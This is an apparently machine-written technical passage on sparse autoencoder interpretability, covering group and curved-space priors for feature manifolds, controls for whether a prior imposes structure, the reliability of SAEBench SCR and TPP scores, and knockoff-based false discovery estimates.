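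In principle, an ordinary dictionary can represent a manifold compactly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* proves that it does so if the manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace, k of the dictionary's columns span that subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and the cosine similarity between any two columns is below 1/(2k − 1). A circle lies in a plane, so k is 2 and the cosine similarity must be below 1/3. However, the theorem assumes an ideal search for the sparsest code, which a trained encoder only approximates.

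The difficulty is finding the groups afterwards. In the paper, cosine similarity did not separate the groups well for latents representing days, colors and temperature. An Ising model worked better. It estimates whether each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for the rest of the code. Both relationships indicate a group, because latents that share a plane fire together and latents that tile a curve exclude each other.

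This method found groups for temperature, color, political bias and, unexpectedly, uncertainty in scientific measurements in Llama 3.1 8B. The Ising model resembles a graph prior whose edges can be negative, but the researchers fit it to the latents only after training. The paper still describes regrouping as an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several manifolds confound the statistics.

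### Block size is an assumption too

With group sparsity, we assume that every feature fits into a block of a chosen size, instead of assuming that every feature has one dimension. If the blocks are too small, features have to split. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced their groups from six latents to two, average absorption in the concept families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%. Even an angle can need more than two latents. In the InceptionV1 block, each of the angle's three main patterns takes up a plane, so together they need six dimensions.

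If the blocks are too large, separate features can share a block. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three straight features in a single three-latent block. Dalili and Mahdavi's penalty on dimensions helped only partly in a synthetic test. It reduced the average number of dimensions used for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, while groups for eight-dimensional features kept nearly all their dimensions.

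Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing block sizes but couldn't get it to work. Larger blocks tended to have greater lengths, so TopK selected them too often. Dividing each length by the square root of the block size favored single latents instead. A separate penalty on size and a version with JumpReLU also failed. An ideal assignment of features to blocks would have had a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but training didn't find it.

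Group sparsity does not identify the coordinates within a block. Rotating a block's latents and decoder columns together changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, just as with an isotropic Gaussian prior. This is appropriate for a circle, which has no preferred axes, but if a block contains two separate features, the rotation can mix them.

It's also unclear how well blocks suit language. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would be a poor fit if applied directly to language, partly because text has structure over time. Dalili and Mahdavi show that blocks can still help with families such as months and countries, but they don't show that most features in a language model need blocks.

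### Curved latent spaces

A block describes the flat space that contains a curve, but not the curve itself. In the weekday circle, for example, only points on the circle represent a day at full strength. Yet group sparsity gives the center no penalty, and a point halfway out gets half the penalty of a point on the circle. Some VAEs instead build the curve's shape into the latent space.

A hyperspherical VAE places its codes on a circle or a sphere. The prior is usually uniform, and the encoder's noise spreads along the surface. If a circle represents the days of the week and the noise is about 19°, the KL penalty is 1.5 nats wherever the mean lies. The penalty therefore favors no day over another and doesn't pull the code towards the center.

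Giving each block its own circle, along with a switch and a strength, would work better than putting an SAE's entire code on one sphere. A single sphere would fix the code's total length, so strengthening one feature would weaken the others, and a token with no active features would have no valid code. With separate circles, the model could represent whether a text mentions a day, how strongly, and which day. It could still use a linear decoder, since two columns are enough to place a circle in activation space.

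Like the hyperbolic prior for trees, a Poincaré VAE uses hyperbolic space, drawn here as a disk in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge. A point 0.9 of the way to the edge is at a hyperbolic distance of 2.9 from the center, and a point 0.99 of the way in the same direction is at 5.3. A linear decoder can't use this extra distance because it works with the flat coordinates, which differ by only 0.09 between the two points, so it would reconstruct them almost identically. A Poincaré VAE therefore needs a nonlinear decoder, and so it loses the property that makes an SAE's dictionary readable, which is that each reconstruction is a sum of fixed directions.

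## How can one tell whether a prior found structure or imposed it?

A prior that assumes blocks pushes the code towards blocks, so blocks in the trained code don't show that the language model has them. The same problem applies to graphs, trees and any other pattern that researchers build into the loss or architecture.

Take two features with perpendicular directions and variance 1, and a prior that gives their latents a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the dictionary already has the right columns and the encoder's noise is fixed, so that the KL term reduces to ½μᵀΛμ. If a holds the true strengths of the features, training minimizes ‖a − μ‖² + (β/2)μᵀΛμ, and the best code is

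μ = (I + (β/2)Λ)⁻¹a

| True correlation of the features | β | Correlation in the code | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 98% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 99.5% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.97 | 91% |

At β = 1, two independent features get strongly correlated latents. At β = 0.1, the false correlation is smaller, but reconstruction loses only 2% of the variance, so the correlation would be easy to miss. The variance lost is more informative than the correlation, because at β = 1 reconstruction with the same prior loses 28% when the prior is wrong and 9% when it is right.

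An autoencoder for droplet shapes shows the same problem. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) added a graph term that keeps similar shapes close together in the latent code. Agreement between clusters in the code and clusters of shapes rose from 0.06 to 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the graph and this score both describe similarity between shapes, so the rise is unsurprising. Regression and interpolation, which the graph term does not directly target, did not improve.

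The most useful evidence comes from properties that the design doesn't guarantee. Muchane and colleagues built their hierarchical SAE so that a child latent can fire only with its parent. When Grandien and colleagues tested it on images, parents and children fired together, but hardly any child was more specific than its parent. The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues also uses a gate to make parents fire with their children, so joint firing is no evidence of a real hierarchy there either. Their second condition, on the directions of the columns, is a better test because training encourages it without guaranteeing it.

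### Reconstruction and likelihood

Comparing the reconstruction error of autoencoders with structured and unstructured priors is fair only if both use the same number of active latents. If the structured prior then does as well, its assumption at least does little harm. The latents may still not track the model's features, as the synthetic tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed. When some features were far more common than others, the SAEs recovered almost only the common ones.

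The same researchers trained SAEs on language models while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. One version fixed the dictionary, another fixed the encoder's directions, and a third kept each dictionary column close to its random starting point. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85), interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing for concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). A V-SAE with the wrong prior might therefore score well on these measures too.

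Held-out likelihood measures how probable a model makes activations that were held out of training. A prior that favors the wrong combinations of latents should score worse, but without a sparsity rule, a linear decoder can compensate for a wrong prior covariance Σ. The impossibility theorem shows more generally that likelihood alone can't identify features. A sparsity rule limits how much the decoder can compensate, but it also makes the likelihood hard to compute, so researchers usually report the ELBO instead. The ELBO can improve just because the encoder approximates the posterior better.

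### Synthetic data

With synthetic data, researchers can compare the dictionary directly with the true features. But if they generate the data from the prior's own assumption, they learn only whether the method works when that assumption holds. For example, Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a training method that assigns target activation frequencies to groups of latents. It recovered 100% of the features when the targets covered the true frequencies and 3.9% when they did not.

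We don't know how realistic the correlations in synthetic data are, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this about their benchmark, SynthSAEBench. They give each feature an underlying value that combines its own noise with 25 random factors shared by all features. They also arrange two thirds of the features in trees whose siblings never fire together. A block prior would probably do badly on this benchmark, because the shared factors create no separate blocks and the siblings exclude each other. We could learn little about language models from that result, because the benchmark's correlations may not be realistic.

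The benchmark's correlations can also be weaker than they look. Suppose two features each fire on 1% of tokens and their underlying values have a correlation of 0.1. They fire together almost twice as often as independent features would, but the correlation between their on/off states is only about 0.009.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength and complexity of the correlations, and the overall ranking of architectures stayed the same. A structured prior could be more sensitive to these changes because it models correlations. A test of such a prior should therefore include data without the assumed structure, to see whether the method still produces blocks.

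### Repeated runs and interventions

Training from several random starting points shows how much of a result is due to chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two runs of an ordinary SAE may share only about 30% of their features. The overlap falls as the number of latents or active latents grows, but it rises with longer training, so a comparison between priors has to keep these settings the same.

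A prior can also make runs agree without finding structure in the activations. In Grandien and colleagues' comparison, the hierarchical SAE had 5,776 links between parents and children in all three runs because the architecture fixes that number. The graph they extracted from a TopK SAE had 3,011 links on average, with a standard deviation of 77. One method listed in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) trains for agreement directly.

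For a block prior, a more informative test would be whether the same features share a block across training runs, because the prior sets the size of the blocks but not which features go into them. Researchers could match latents across runs by their dictionary columns, then count how often two latents that share a block in one run also share one in another. With 2,048 latents in blocks of 16, 0.7% of these pairs would share a block again by chance.

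Interventions can show that the language model responds to a direction, which the other tests can't. But if researchers replace an activation with an edited reconstruction, they also remove everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe avoiding this by adding only the change, W(z′ − z), to the original activation. They also describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using. Conversely, removing a feature the model uses may have no effect if another route can take over.

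To test a claim about a block, researchers need to edit the whole block and compare the effect with equally large edits to random groups of latents. Otherwise they may confirm only that some latents in the block matter.

### Shuffled graphs and wrong blocks

The most direct control is to retrain the autoencoder with the wrong structure, such as a graph whose links have been shuffled. If the shuffled graph works as well as the real one, the benefit comes from smoothing or shrinkage in general, not from the particular links.

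Shuffling the latents in a V-SAE's prior works as a control only if the latents already have identities, for example because training starts from an existing SAE whose latents the researchers have grouped. Untrained latents are interchangeable, so relabeling the nodes of the prior's graph, or sorting the latents into different blocks of the same size, only changes their order. In that case, researchers have to change the shape of the graph by rewiring its edges, or change the sizes of the blocks.

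The penalty also has to be equally strong in both runs, and using the same β may not ensure this. Rewiring a graph can change the eigenvalues of Λ, and therefore the penalty on a typical code, even if every latent keeps the same number of edges. Comparing the two graphs over a range of β, at matched sparsity, would be safer.

Other fields offer examples of this control. *GraphPathology enables geometry-aware reconstruction of spatial transcriptomics from sparse molecular measurements* (2026), a study of gene activity in tissue, permuted the nodes of its graph in one control and rewired the edges in another. A stricter version also preserved the number of edges in each of three ranges of physical length. The study combined five random graphs with three training seeds so that no result depended on a single random graph.

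In *Graph-Augmented LSTM for Forecasting Sparse Anomalies in Graph-Structured Time Series* (2025), shuffling the neighbors in a traffic network lowered the F1 score from 0.85 to 0.77. The paper describes this both as losing about half the graph's benefit and as doing no better than a model without a graph. These descriptions conflict. If half the benefit survived the shuffle, that half did not depend on which places were connected.

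No SAE study appears to have retrained its model with a shuffled graph or wrong blocks. Grandien and colleagues scored random selections of latents and links as a baseline, but did not train a model with a shuffled tree. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used a related control, a random dictionary with the same width and sparsity as the SAE. The researchers specified in advance which results would make them revise their claim. The trained SAE clearly outperformed the random dictionary, which did worse than the unprocessed activations on every task in the main comparison. So a random control can separate good dictionaries from bad ones if the task is demanding enough.

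### Two scores that disagree

Baker and Li at first took two scores from SAEBench, a widely used set of tests, as evidence that their V-SAE was better organized than an ordinary SAE. Both scores involve setting some latents to zero and measuring the effect on probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property such as a person's profession.

*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe that may have learned the wrong cue. For example, researchers train it to recognize professors from texts in which all professors are men and everyone else is a woman. They then remove the N latents most associated with gender and test the probe on balanced texts. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

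SCR = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

If the biased probe's accuracy is 60% before the removal and 66% after it, and a probe trained on balanced texts has an accuracy of 90%, SCR is 0.2.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) measures whether researchers can remove one class without affecting similar ones. They train one probe for each of several professions and remove the N latents that matter most to one of them:

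TPP = accuracy lost by that probe − average accuracy lost by the others

A loss of 20 percentage points for the target and 5 for the others gives a TPP of 0.15.

N is the number of latents the test removes, although Baker and Li described it as a sparsity threshold when they reported these scores in 2025. At N = 64, near the V-SAE's best scores, the test removes the equivalent of 5% of the V-SAE's live latents but less than 1% of the SAE's.

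Having fewer live latents can raise both scores because a concept then has fewer of them to split across. Suppose gender takes up 10 latents in one autoencoder and 60 in another. Removing 10 latents can delete gender completely from the first but leaves most of it in the second. The same applies to a profession in TPP. Both scores can therefore rise even if the live latents don't separate concepts any better.

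However, this doesn't fully explain the 2025 TPP scores. Removing latents hurt the target class less in the V-SAE than in the SAE, and the V-SAE scored higher because the removal had smaller side effects on the other classes.

In the 2026 rewrite, Baker and Li compared the two autoencoders with matched numbers of live latents:

| | V-SAE | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.102 | 0.020 |
| TPP | 0.106 | 0.191 |

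The number of live latents may therefore explain the V-SAE's advantage on TPP, but not its advantage on SCR. Both scores are meant to measure how well an autoencoder separates concepts, yet different autoencoders score higher on each.

### An audit of the benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested whether such scores reflect SAE quality. It used 35 SAEs of five types, trained on SynthSAEBench, and versions of the benchmark tasks built from SynthSAEBench's known features. It also included a perfect SAE that had 4,096 of the true directions as its dictionary and always gave the correct code.

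The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the SAEs matched their ranking by similarity between dictionary columns and true directions. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The last column is a control that uses features too rare to expect the SAEs to learn them, so its values should be near zero.

| Latents removed (N) | SCR | TPP | TPP, rare features |
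|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| 100 | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 500 | −0.64 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

At the usual N = 10, TPP was unrelated to dictionary quality. At every N in the table, it was higher for SAEs whose latents were worse at detecting their features. SCR looked better at N = 10, but the perfect SAE scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained ones, and its correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the synthetic data.

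At N = 50 and above, better SAEs tended to get *lower* SCR scores. Baker and Li's V-SAE had its clearest advantage on SCR between N = 32 and N = 64, so even if that advantage is real, it may not mean the V-SAE is a better SAE.

Chanin also followed four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B through training. At N = 500, both scores fell as training continued, so by these scores an untrained SAE would be better than a trained one.

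Repeated tests of the same SAE gave different scores. On one Gemma SAE, two single tests had to differ by more than 0.031 on SCR at N = 10, or 0.083 on TPP at N = 50, for the difference to be reliable. Baker and Li's matched comparison has gaps of 0.082 on SCR and 0.085 on TPP. The thresholds depend on the SAE and on N, and they don't account for variation between training runs, so the reversal on TPP could be mostly noise.

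Chanin recommends against using either score. The most reliable alternative in the audit was sae-probes, which measures how well a few latents can detect a property. It uses 113 data sets instead of the 5 in SAEBench's original probing test, and chooses the probes' settings by cross-validation. It still had trouble distinguishing variants of the same architecture, and V-SAEs that differ only in their prior would be such variants.

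The sae-probes benchmark also cannot test the dictionary, because it uses only the encoder. When Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's dictionary columns so that latents had the wrong directions, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, while the SCR and TPP scores fell to about zero. A study of structured priors would therefore need a separate test of the dictionary, such as an intervention.

### False discoveries

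Anyone who tests thousands of latents will find some that seem meaningful by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addressed this with model-X knockoffs, artificial copies of the latents that have the same correlations as the originals but add no information about the property of interest. A classifier receives both, and a latent counts as a discovery only if the classifier relies on it much more than on its copy. The number of cases in which the classifier relies more on the copy, by the same margin, gives an estimate of how many discoveries are false.

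Enkhbayar applied the method to the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, the method identified 129 latents as carrying information about whether a review was positive. The other 383 could represent something other than sentiment or repeat information that another latent provides, although Enkhbayar suggests in places that they are noise.

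The 10% guarantee is also doubtful here, because it requires the latents and their copies to be interchangeable, and Enkhbayar drew the copies from a Gaussian distribution. A sparse latent is exactly zero on many inputs, but its Gaussian copy almost never is, so the two are easy to tell apart.

Claims about links between latents need even stricter controls for chance findings. Testing every pair among 2,048 latents at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 105,000 false links if no real ones existed.

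A correlated prior would make knockoffs less useful. With Enkhbayar's settings, a latent that is independent of the others has a correlation of only 0.05 with its knockoff copy. In a block where every pair of latents has a correlation of 0.8, each latent's correlation with its copy rises to 0.6, so the classifier has more trouble telling them apart.
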